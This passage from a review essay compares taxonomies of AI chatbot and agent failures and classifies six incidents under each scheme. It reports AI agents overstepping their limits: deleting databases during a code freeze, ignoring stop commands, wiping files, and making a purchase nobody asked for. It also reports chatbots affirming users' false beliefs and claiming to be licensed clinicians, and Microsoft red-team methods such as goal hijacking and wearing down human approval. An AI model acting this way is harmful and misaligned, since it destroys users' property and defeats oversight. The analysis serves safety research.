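| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and does not say so | A cook asks for a cake without eggs, gets a recipe with eggs and never replies |
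| Partial recovery | Someone spots a failure, but the AI only partly repairs it | The AI fixes a spreadsheet formula but not the totals that depend on it |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal goes unmet and no other archetype explains why | A wedding speech meets every request but is unusable |

The confidence trap is a form of over-reliance. Most of the other archetypes describe what happened in the exchange and don't require the user to have accepted anything. Two, the death spiral and the partial recovery, fit awkwardly under "invisible". The definition of the death spiral includes the user's corrections and growing frustration, which are reactions that make a failure visible. A partial recovery can also begin with the user pointing out the problem. The annotation rules allow for this with a "mixed" label for conversations in which the user caught some failures and missed others.

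Potts and Sudhof found a failure in 63 percent of conversations, and 79 percent of those failures were invisible. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss most of the failures.

The 63 percent includes any conversation with at least one failure, even if the user got what they came for. An earlier version of the study counted only conversations in which the user's goal went unmet, and put the rate at 18 percent. That version also used a different sample and a simpler annotation method, so its stricter definition may not explain the whole gap. The invisible share hardly changed between versions (78 and 79 percent), so it is more robust than the overall failure rate.

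### Why the annotators agreed

Potts and Sudhof measured how well model annotators agreed when they saw only the signal reports, only the transcript, or both. These are the kappa values, with three of the archetypes listed separately:

| | Signal reports only | Both | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of failure (none, visible, invisible or mixed) | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| All archetypes | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
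| Confidence trap | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Walkaway | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Drift | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Annotators agreed most when they saw only the signal reports. An annotator with a transcript has to decide what the user wanted, whether a claim was false and whether an omission mattered. The reports already contain answers to these questions, so annotators who see nothing else just have to match the same list of signals to an archetype. Annotators who also see the transcript have to make those judgments again.

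The figure of 0.84 therefore applies only to the last step of the process. In the first step, where models read the transcripts and recorded signals, overall agreement was 0.65 for signals about the AI and 0.59 for signals about the user. Annotators who work from the same reports can agree with each other even if the reports are wrong. For example, annotators given the reports agreed almost perfectly on the confidence trap, but it depends on judgements like "factual error" and "false confidence", for which kappa was only 0.49 and 0.46.

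Results for drift were poor in every condition, probably because its definition overlaps with that of the silent mismatch. Both cover cases where an AI answers a different but related question.

Models may also share blind spots, and two of the three that recorded signals were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Potts and Sudhof reasonably defend using models anyway, because a person might need extensive research to judge a single transcript that involves complex code or obscure facts. For the earlier version of the study, each read 100 transcripts alongside a model's analysis, and they reported that the model consistently caught problems they tended to overlook. But people who see a verdict before forming their own may simply find it persuasive. The two-step procedure that Schemmer and colleagues use, in which people answer before they see the AI's advice, would have been a better check.

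### One-turn conversations and silent departures

About 63 percent of the conversations consist of one message and one reply, a figure that matches the failure rate by coincidence. In these conversations the user never responds to the reply, so any failure is invisible by definition.

Potts and Sudhof reply with a separate count of conversations that had more than one turn. All eight archetypes still appeared, but the invisible share fell from 79 to 50 percent. From these two figures we can work out how much the short conversations matter. If s is the share of all failures that came from one-turn conversations, then

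s + 0.5(1 − s) = 0.79

and s is 0.58. Nearly three quarters of the invisible failures (0.58 / 0.79) thus came from conversations in which the user had no chance to object. The 50 percent is a better estimate of how often people let a failure pass when they could have said something. Even that may be too high, since a longer conversation can also fail in its final reply.

A user who leaves without comment may also be satisfied. Someone who wanted a rough idea for dinner may have been happy with the recipe that ignored half the request. The definition of the walkaway partly excludes such cases by requiring that the last reply did not fully meet the user's need. But the annotators have to guess that need from the request, and those who read only the transcripts agreed about the walkaway barely more than chance would predict. Potts and Sudhof accept that their ratings are judgements about quality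 and do not measure whether users were satisfied.

### The rerun on newer models

The WildChat conversations in this study come from models that are now several generations old, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 single-turn prompts from the data to several newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent.

In the earlier version of the paper, Claude Opus read about a thousand failed conversations and judged that 94 percent of the failures would probably persist with a more capable model, because they came from how the AI behaved rather than what it was able to do. For example, models often answered when they should have asked what the user meant. The rerun tested this judgement directly, and at least three quarters of the failures on these prompts disappeared. Failures that come from behaviour may not last, because a new model may behave differently as well as know more.

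Some of the improvement may not be real. In the earlier version, Potts and Sudhof noted that their annotator was much more capable than the model it was assessing, and that anyone monitoring the latest models would lack this advantage. An annotator that easily finds an old model's mistakes might miss the subtler mistakes of a model as good as itself. The rerun also provides little evidence about death spirals, which take several turns to develop. The archetypes may well stay useful for longer than the percentages, which people should not use to describe current chatbots.

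### Fluent and novice users

In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof used the archetypes to compare people who were good at working with AI and people who were not. They sampled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and used a model to rate the user's fluency in each one.

The second study's main analysis leaves out two odd groups of transcripts. More than 4,300 were variations on a single viral prompt for writing instructions to the image generator Midjourney, and the results seem mostly to have missed what the user specified. Another 1,654 apparently came from someone running a bot in a gaming chat group. The first study probably contained some of the Midjourney prompts too, since the second study's transcripts up to October 2023 came from the first. This one template could therefore have added many failures to the 63 percent.

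In the remaining 20,969 conversations, the most fluent users had more failures than the least fluent:

| | Most fluent | Least fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Potts and Sudhof attribute fluent users' higher failure rate to the harder tasks they attempt. A regression supports this explanation, since fluency was associated with more success when task complexity and conversation length were held constant. Partial recoveries were particularly associated with the most fluent users, and walkaways with the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof recommend that designers encourage users to question and refine the AI's output, even if this makes the product less smooth to use.

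The link between fluency and visible failure is partly built into the method, though. The model rated fluency from the same transcript, with higher ratings for behaviour such as refining a request over several turns and lower ratings for passive acceptance. A user who corrects the AI is therefore likely to be rated more fluent, and the correction also makes the failure visible. A regression cannot separate two measurements of the same behaviour. A fairer test would rate people's fluency in one conversation and use that rating to predict what happens in their next.

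### Disempowerment

A user can get what they asked for and still be worse off. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classify conversations by whether they could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this situational disempowerment.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might distort the person's beliefs by leading them to believe that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might distort their value judgement by pressuring them to rank economic needs above conservation, although they care more about the forest. Or it might distort their action by misstating their position in a public comment that they let it draft because they were short of time.

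Under this definition, losing a skill is not disempowering in itself. A sailor who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is no less empowered. The loss of skills that worried Bainbridge would count as disempowerment only if people needed those skills to see their situation accurately or to act on their values.

Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to visiting a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and largely determines how patients understand their own health. Every appointment has this potential, but disempowerment becomes actual only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their best interest. The researchers recorded actual disempowerment when a transcript showed signs of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message the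 AI had written. In one pattern, users sent such messages to partners or relatives and later said things like "it wasn't me".

They also rated four amplifying factors, which are not disempowerment but might make it more likely:

- **Authority projection:** the user treats the AI as a superior whose guidance is final.
- **Attachment:** the user forms a strong emotional bond with the AI, for example as a romantic partner.
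- **Reliance and dependency:** the user has trouble functioning without the AI, a problem that also appears in incidents involving AI agents.
- **Vulnerability:** the user is in distress, such as a mental health crisis.

Disempowerment, both potential and actual, was generally more common where these factors were more severe.

The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Claude models rated each conversation and summarised the patterns, so that the researchers could study them without reading private chats. Among the severe ratings, potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048 percent of conversations, and that actions had been in 0.018 percent. They found no actual distortion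 of value judgements, but they could have detected it only if users recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation.

The rates behind these averages vary widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, as did about 5 percent of those on health and on society and culture. In software development, which made up around 40 percent of use, the rate was below 1 percent. The averages therefore greatly understate the risk for people who seek personal advice.

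In a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user had actually adopted a false belief, presumably because the user did not know it was false. Ratings were well below average when the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but this was to be expected because Sharma and colleagues often identified those cases by the user's regret.

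A developer who trains a model to earn good ratings could therefore encourage disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. On 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowerment. That is better than raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model did not correct the problem either.

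More than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because a classifier that rated every case "mild" would also be within one level on all but the severe cases. The researchers advise against treating their rates as precise.

The two taxonomies can disagree about the same conversation. In conversations that put the user's beliefs at risk, the AI most often validated what the user already thought, for instance by replying "CONFIRMED" to claims of persecution, and rarely invented anything. A user who wants agreement and gets it has achieved their goal, so an annotator looking for unmet goals could record a success. The same could happen when someone asks for a breakup message and sends it unchanged. The 63 percent and 0.076 percent figures are therefore not competing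 estimates of how often chatbots fail.

### Twenty-two patterns from one user

Both research teams examined conversations one at a time, so they could not follow a failure that developed over weeks. Someone who works on one project for months can follow such a failure. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) describes 22 patterns that Beyer collected during more than 660 hours of legal work with Claude, over about 80 sessions.

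One failure is "prior decay", in which the AI gradually stops following an earlier correction. In a case about water damage, a contractor's moisture meter showed readings of 999, meaning off the scale, at the start of the work. Claude began to describe these as the final readings, taken after five weeks of drying. Beyer corrected it, but three sessions later Claude repeated the mistake. Each document looked plausible by itself, so an annotator who read only the later session would probably have missed it.

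Beyer also divides "hallucination", the usual word for made-up output, into six patterns that may need different remedies. Giving the AI more source material should help if it is filling a gap in its knowledge, but if it tends to confirm its own work when asked to check it, the user has to check the work against another source. When Beyer asked Claude to explain how a case supported his argument, it gave a detailed account of a ruling that did not exist as described, and the error was found only through an outside source.

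Such examples can show that a failure happens, but not how common it is or whether other people would encounter it. All the evidence comes from one user, one AI system and one kind of work. An error entered the list only when it annoyed Beyer enough that he stopped and asked Claude what kind of mistake it was. He acknowledges that this favours severe errors and errors that come in clusters, a selection bias that random samples of logs avoid. The categories also rest partly on Claude's explanations of its mistakes, which conflicts with Beyer's own finding that an AI gives convincing but wrong explanations of its mistakes ("retrospective coherence bias").

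Nobody has measured whether two people would apply the patterns in the same way. Measuring this would first require a settled codebook, since T stands for "step repetition" in the list of patterns and for "retrospective coherence bias" elsewhere. Beyer also predicted five chains in which one error would lead to another, and reports confirming none of them. When he tried the scheme on simulated business negotiations, he needed more than 40 additional codes.

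## Failures found when AI agents act for people

An AI agent can act on its own mistake, sometimes harming people who have never used it, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only after a person acts on it. A transcript of the conversation may show little of what the agent's mistake led to, but news reports often cover the consequences. Wang and colleagues built their taxonomy of agent failures from publicly reported incidents. In one, a gym member lost a place on a waitlist because somebody else's agent was testing which actions the booking system allowed.

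### From 3,754 records to 695 incidents

The researchers started with two public collections as they stood on 17 June 2026: the AIAAIC Repository, with 2,249 records, and the AI Incident Database, with 1,505. Neither is close to a full list of agent failures. When the researchers compared 20 records from one with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, only six incidents appeared in both.

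Many reports about agents never use the word "agent", so the team searched by the names of 98 products that met its definition of an agent, by the collections' own "agentic" tag, and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. The searches found 979 records, including 29 duplicates. The team checked the other 950 against the linked news reports and excluded 255, leaving 695. Of the excluded records, 135 involved no deployed agent, 52 involved an agent that had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved a problem that did not arise between an agent and the people around it, such as a dispute over training data.

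The counts are incomplete because the search missed relevant incidents. The team rechecked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over and found 23 relevant ones. If that sample is typical, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents, or a quarter of those in the two collections.

The definition of an agent is also broad, covering any AI system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward a user's goals. The corpus therefore includes Alexa and ChatGPT as well as coding agents. Wang and colleagues wanted the less autonomous systems as a baseline, to see how the same failure changes when a system does more on its own. Only a minority of the incidents involve agents in the narrower sense of something like Claude Code.

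### Twelve modes in three stages

The stages come from 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction that Amershi and colleagues published in 2019. The guidelines advise designers on four phases of use: initially, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time. Wang and colleagues treated these phases as points where an interaction can break down. They merged "initially" into "during interaction" because users may still be unsure what an agent is and what it can do long after it has started work.

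Two researchers derived the modes within each stage by describing what had broken down in 200 of the incidents and grouping the descriptions. They split a mode when its incidents differed in what the user could have done, and merged modes that described the same breakdown from different positions.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
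| During interaction | Unclear agent role | Users do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role it is acting | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
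| | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop it before it takes effect | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or hand over to a person, and this does not restore control | 42 | 17 |
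| | No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo or correct the result, or get a remedy | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or from what the user now wants | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose gradually extends to others | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they used to manage | 54 | 5 |

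An incident can have several modes, and the counts add up to 1,142, or about 1.6 per incident. Behavioral drift had the lowest kappa (0.74). A coder can recognise drift only by knowing how the agent behaved before, and a news report may not include that.

The researchers also coded each incident as low or high autonomy. Autonomy is low if the user takes part in the work and is involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or observes. Coders judged autonomy by the role people actually held when the failure happened, so an agent that broke a code freeze, as Jason Lemkin's did, counts as high autonomy whatever its user had ordered. They coded 453 incidents as low and 242 as high. The two coders agreed more closely on autonomy (kappa 0.95) than on any mode.

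### The same modes in different forms

All 12 modes occur at both low and high autonomy, but according to Wang and colleagues they take different forms. At low autonomy, limited visibility usually means one unseen action. For example, an Alexa device in Portland recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, who told them. At high autonomy, a whole task can go unseen. A user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone.

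Repair also changes when an AI agent acts for someone, because it can mean restoring what the agent destroyed instead of removing a false statement. Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the removal of this claim lasted only three days. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and recovering the user's files was largely impossible.

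"No timely intervention" occurs mostly at high autonomy (54 of 60 incidents). In one case, a coding agent in the editor Cursor deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. "Unhealthy dependency" occurs mostly at low autonomy (only 5 of 54 incidents involved high autonomy), since a person can become attached to a chatbot that only talks.

The corpus has more low-autonomy incidents, so shares are easier to compare than counts. The code "no timely intervention" applies to 22 percent of high-autonomy incidents and 1 percent of low-autonomy ones, while "dependency" applies to 2 percent and 11 percent. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from such gaps, because their sources show what journalists reported, not how often incidents happen. The gap in intervention is also partly built into the codes, because an incident counts as low autonomy if the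 user is involved at each contribution, and such a user can usually intervene.

A related problem weakens the finding that every mode occurs at both levels of autonomy, because broad categories are more likely to appear at both. "Unhealthy dependency" covers people who fall in love with a companion chatbot as well as drivers who stop supervising Tesla's Autopilot. If the researchers had split these into two modes, the second might well have appeared only at high autonomy. They acknowledge that they built the categories from mostly low-autonomy incidents, and that a corpus with more autonomous agents might have led them to divide the cases differently.

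### The Kiro outage

The main example of overextended authority is an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro make changes to a live system. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a service was down for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which a change like this would normally require.

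Wang and colleagues argue that the agent inherited a set of permissions and also took over the engineer's place in a process of control. A two-person rule assumes that each person makes a decision, but this engineer had left the decision to Kiro.

Amazon disputes the story. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

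The two sides disagree more about who was to blame than about what happened, since both trace the fault to the permissions. Kiro reportedly chose to delete the environment, which Amazon's comparison with other tools leaves out. An ordinary script with the same access would have deleted it only if someone had written that instruction. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the incident, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the user was simply at fault.

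The case also shows how much a taxonomy built on press reports depends on wording. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* qualifies nearly every claim with "reportedly" or "allegedly" and records Amazon's denial. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" the two-person sign-off, but the Financial Times reported that the engineers did not need one. The difference affects the remedy, because a company should enforce a rule better if an agent got past it but has to create one if none applied. The definition of this mode also refers to permissions that "gradually extend", but the published accounts describe no gradual change, only one task and one misconfigured role.

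Outsiders may not get a full account of these failures. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI was removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

### Why the configuration matters

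From cases like these, Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure depends on the deployment configuration, meaning the permissions, checkpoints, visibility and undo options an AI system runs with. They stress how much the agent does between check-ins with a person, whether a check-in comes before the step that matters, and whether anyone can undo that step. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card, whereas the same model without the power to buy would have given him a list.

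If this is right, common safeguards such as lowering an agent's autonomy leave gaps, because they address the model or the autonomy level and not the whole arrangement. Since every failure mode also occurs at low autonomy, Wang and colleagues argue that a lower setting changes which form of failure a deployment produces "rather than whether it produces one". Their data cannot show that lower autonomy has no effect on whether failures occur, because a collection of incidents leaves out the times when nothing went wrong. Changing the form of failure may also achieve most of what people want from the safeguard, since nobody would have reported Operator for merely listing some overpriced eggs.

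The taxonomies' claims about approval steps are better supported. An agent can skip the step or take on the authority of the person it was meant to ask. Users can get into the habit of approving everything. The one operation that needed a checkpoint may also lack one. Someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. There was no check between the request and the export, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

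Testing the model alone leaves a different gap. Safety benchmarks for agents typically fix the user's role and score whether the model behaves safely, for instance by refusing a harmful instruction. Such scores do not measure what went wrong for the man who wanted eggs. An agent with access to his card misread an ordinary request, and he had no chance to correct it.

A long run without trouble is not much reassurance, because people stop checking and old permissions stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. For example, Copilot kept returning cached content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private.

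In many of these incidents, people could do little except let the system run or shut it off. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the company disabled the whole feature. A German man whose Alexa began playing loud music at 2 am could not stop it from his phone, and the police had to enter his flat and unplug it. Typing a prohibition into the prompt does not solve this problem, because the agent weighs it against its other instructions. Undo is hard to add later because it works only if the agent's actions preserve whatever is needed to reverse them. A designer could, for example, keep deleted files recoverable by denying the agent any command that bypasses the recycle bin.

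The configuration argument is plausible, but this study does not test it. No incident shows one model doing the same task under two configurations, so Wang and colleagues have to compare different products. Their incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly from the later years, so a difference they attribute to autonomy could instead come from newer models or from changes in what journalists reported. Their two autonomy bands also omit the distinction most important to the argument. They class a system as high-autonomy whether the user approves its plan in advance or sees only a summary afterwards, although the user could have prevented a failure only in the first case.

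It would help to add fields to both collections for the agent's autonomy, the number of actions since a person was last involved, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether the result could be undone. Neither collection has these fields now. Wang and colleagues also describe an experiment that would settle the matter. It would keep the model and the task fixed, vary the configuration, and record whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure. For example, researchers could give Operator the same shopping request twice, once with a confirmation before payment and once with an hour to cancel the order.

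### Two schemes for developers

Developers have their own taxonomies, built to find faults in a system rather than to describe its users' experiences. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, which classifies failures in teams of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. Bryan, Severi and colleagues wrote *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) for Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Their taxonomy lists ways in which agents could fail or come under attack.

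| | Wang and colleagues | MAST | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A reported incident | The log of one run by a team of agents | A way in which a system could fail |
| Evidence | 695 incidents | 150 logs to build the scheme, over 1,600 labelled with it | Interviews, reviews and tests, then a year of simulated attacks |
| Categories | 12 in three stages | 14 in three groups | 27 in four groups, plus seven added in 2026 |
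| Agreement (kappa) | 0.74 to 0.93, by mode | 0.88 overall | No figure |
| Where a human appears | As the user or a person affected | Outside the log, as whoever set the task | As an approver to deceive, or as a victim |

MAST groups failures into system design issues, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history; misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input; and poor checking of the result. Suppose one agent writes a program and another tests it. If the tester reports a bug and the writer ignores the report, MAST has a category for that. MAST doesn't cover what happens to the person who then runs the program, but the other scheme would class it as "failure goes undetected" if the person suspected nothing. The two schemes can therefore describe successive parts of one event.

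The kappa of 0.88 comes from people who coded only 15 logs, too few to learn much about rare failure modes. A language model labelled the larger collection described in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and its kappa against human coders was 0.77. Agreement was 0.79 on systems that were not used to build the scheme. Wang and colleagues have not yet done a similar check with new coders or new sources.

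MAST's categories partly reflect how its teams were organised. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private and answer to different principals. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, do not apply to such agents because they assume a process that all the agents share. New modes appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has the capability it needs. Wang and colleagues had no incident in which agents acted for parties with conflicting interests, and they think such a case is the most likely to need a new mode in their own taxonomy.

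*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to teams of agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, later agents gave a confident estimate without checking that earlier agents had found any real evidence, a clear verification failure. Another team drifted to a middling estimate, a failure that did not fit any single MAST mode. According to the paper, it is feasible to predict a team's likely failures from its structure alone. That would make MAST useful for prediction, but matching three cases to modes after the fact does not show that such prediction is feasible.

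Microsoft's scheme classifies failures in two ways. Failures are "novel" if they occur only with agents and "existing" if other AI systems have them too. They are "security" failures if they compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, and "safety" failures if they typically harm users or society. Several of the 27 failure modes involve people. In "human-in-the-loop bypass", an attacker might flood a user with approval requests until the user stops reading them. In "insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent", an agent asks permission to send an email but doesn't say who will receive it or what it contains. Other modes include attachment to an agent and an organisation's loss of knowledge.

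These categories would be hard to apply to real cases. Bryan and colleagues illustrate "prioritization leading to user safety issues" with an agent that deletes old database entries to make room for new ones. Their example of "misinterpretation of instructions" is an agent that deletes a whole table when told to "get rid of" a record. "Excessive agency" covers an agent that takes actions beyond what anyone expected. Someone who knows only that an agent deleted a database could choose any of the three, and each belongs to a different group. Many of the security modes also assume an attacker. "Incorrect permissions" seems to fit the Kiro outage, but its definition requires a "threat actor" who exploits the permissions, and the outage involved none.

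The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy mostly predicted failures. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of attacks on deployed systems, which confirmed some of those predictions and falsified others. It adds seven failure modes, including "goal hijacking", in which instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent, and "session context contamination", in which an attacker plants information early in a session that biases later steps.

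The red team exploited human approval more consistently than anything else. It wore users down with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Some attacks needed no human interaction after someone had started the agent. Microsoft gives no counts, and attacks by professionals do not show how often approval fails by accident. Still, the result and Microsoft's view that testing the model alone will not reveal such failures both independently support Wang and colleagues.

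Microsoft advises developers to keep asking for approval but change what the user sees. They should break compound actions into parts, require more approval for actions that are hard to reverse, and write the request from the underlying commands rather than the agent's description of them. Grigorev let "terraform destroy" run because the agent's explanation sounded logical. A request based on Terraform's list of what it was about to delete would have included the live course platform, though Grigorev would still have had to read the request to notice.

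## Coverage and overlap of the schemes

Researchers tend to illustrate a scheme with cases that suit it, so we can compare the schemes more fairly by classifying the same incidents under all of them. We can then check which incidents fit each scheme and whether different schemes group them the same way.

### Six incidents

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 struck a seawall at San Francisco airport, and three of its 291 passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. The aircraft was below the altitude selected in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not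 control airspeed. Neither he nor the pilot monitoring nor the observer noted the change. The crew became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to abandon the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer climb away.

Wang and colleagues describe the other five incidents, drawing on news reports and incident databases. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it.

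The consulting firm Deloitte produced an A$440,000 report for an Australian government department with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The report contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication.

In the fourth incident, the Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database during a code freeze. In the fifth, an agent built on the OpenClaw software started deleting the Gmail inbox of an alignment director at Meta. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the agent kept going until she reached her computer and ended the process. By then, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

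In the last incident, therapy chatbots on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed clinicians and made up credentials and licence numbers.

### One table for all the schemes

The table gives each incident one category per scheme, chosen for the main failure. The last column shows the mode that Wang and colleagues use the incident to illustrate, although their coders could assign several modes to one incident. A dash means the scheme has no informative category. "Setting only" means the level would have been the same if nothing had gone wrong.

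| Incident | Level of automation | Reliance | Situation awareness | Failure mechanism | Conversation archetype | Agent failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asiana 214 | 7 expected, 1 in fact | Over-reliance | Perception error | Interaction breakdown | – | (Limited visibility) |
| Tesla Autopilot | 7, setting only | Over-reliance | Perception error | Systemic failure | – | Unhealthy dependency |
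| Deloitte report | 4, setting only | Over-reliance | – | Elementary failure | Confidence trap | Failure goes undetected |
| Replit deletion | 4 ordered, 7 in fact | – | Perception error | Interaction breakdown | – | Insufficient control |
| OpenClaw deletion | 7, then 10 | – | – | Interaction breakdown | Death spiral | Intervention or handoff failure |
| Therapy chatbots | 4, setting only | Over-reliance | – | Elementary failure | Confidence trap | Unclear agent role |

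Several of these placements are debatable. The Asiana crew's error could be one of perception or comprehension. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the automation inadequately, which suggests a comprehension error. But the airspeed was on display, and even a pilot who misunderstood the modes would have seen the problem by reading it, so the table classifies the case as a perception error.

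The agent failure mode for Asiana is in brackets because an autothrottle is not an AI agent. The definition of "limited visibility" still fits, since the crew did not know what the autothrottle was doing. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) supports this reading, arguing that in many aviation cases the interface did not show the crew what the automation was doing, even when the automation performed as designed.

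The Tesla's failure is systemic if a crossing trailer was outside the conditions that Autopilot was designed for. Roberts treats known limitations as elementary failures, so under that approach it would be elementary instead. The invented references and licences both count as elementary failures because a single function, stating facts correctly, failed. The category fits them loosely, since a language model that invents a reference has not broken down the way a sensor does. But any argument for reclassifying one of these cases would probably apply to the other.

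Applying "over-reliance" and "confidence trap" to the therapy chatbots assumes that at least one user believed the false claim. This is reasonable, since Wang and colleagues quote an account of the bots misleading users in this way. "Death spiral" is also a slightly loose fit for the OpenClaw case, because Potts and Sudhof defined it for an AI that keeps giving much the same output despite corrections, and here the repeated output was an action.

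### Where the schemes run out

Every incident has a level, but in three of them the level describes only the setting. In the other three, the level is informative because the machine was not working at the one the person expected. The Asiana pilot had unintentionally turned off automatic speed control. The Replit agent made changes when it should only have proposed them, and the OpenClaw agent carried on as if its user could not intervene.

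Reliance requires an output that someone can accept, and neither Lemkin nor the Meta director accepted a wrong output at the decisive moment. Lemkin had forbidden changes, and the director objected as soon as she saw the deletions.

Situation awareness applies only to an operator who is following events. Lemkin counts as one, and he lacked a basic fact because he learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The Deloitte consultants had no changing process to follow, only a finished text that they could have checked at any time. The Meta director was an operator, but her awareness was good. She saw the deletions, understood them and could tell that more would follow.

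Conversation archetypes need a transcript, so they can't be applied to a wordless exchange between a pilot and an autothrottle. A transcript may also miss the main failure. In Lemkin's case, that failure was the agent's deletion of the database, which fits no archetype. The agent's false statement that he could not restore the database might count as a confidence trap if he believed it.

Only the mechanism and agent taxonomies have an informative category for all six incidents. The choice of incidents favoured these two, because Wang and colleagues supplied five of the incidents as examples of their own modes, and Skraaning and Jamieson had used the Asiana crash to illustrate theirs. A set of cases drawn from chat logs would have favoured the archetypes.

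Coverage also depends on what counts as a failure. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) lists 38 events, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and needlessly complex remote controls for video recorders. A taxonomy with no category for the remote controls covers less of that list, but the omission would matter little to a safety regulator.

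### Counting pairs

The Rand index measures how similarly two schemes group the incidents, whatever names they use. It goes through every pair of incidents and checks whether each scheme joins the pair in one category or separates it. The index is the share of pairs on which the two schemes agree:

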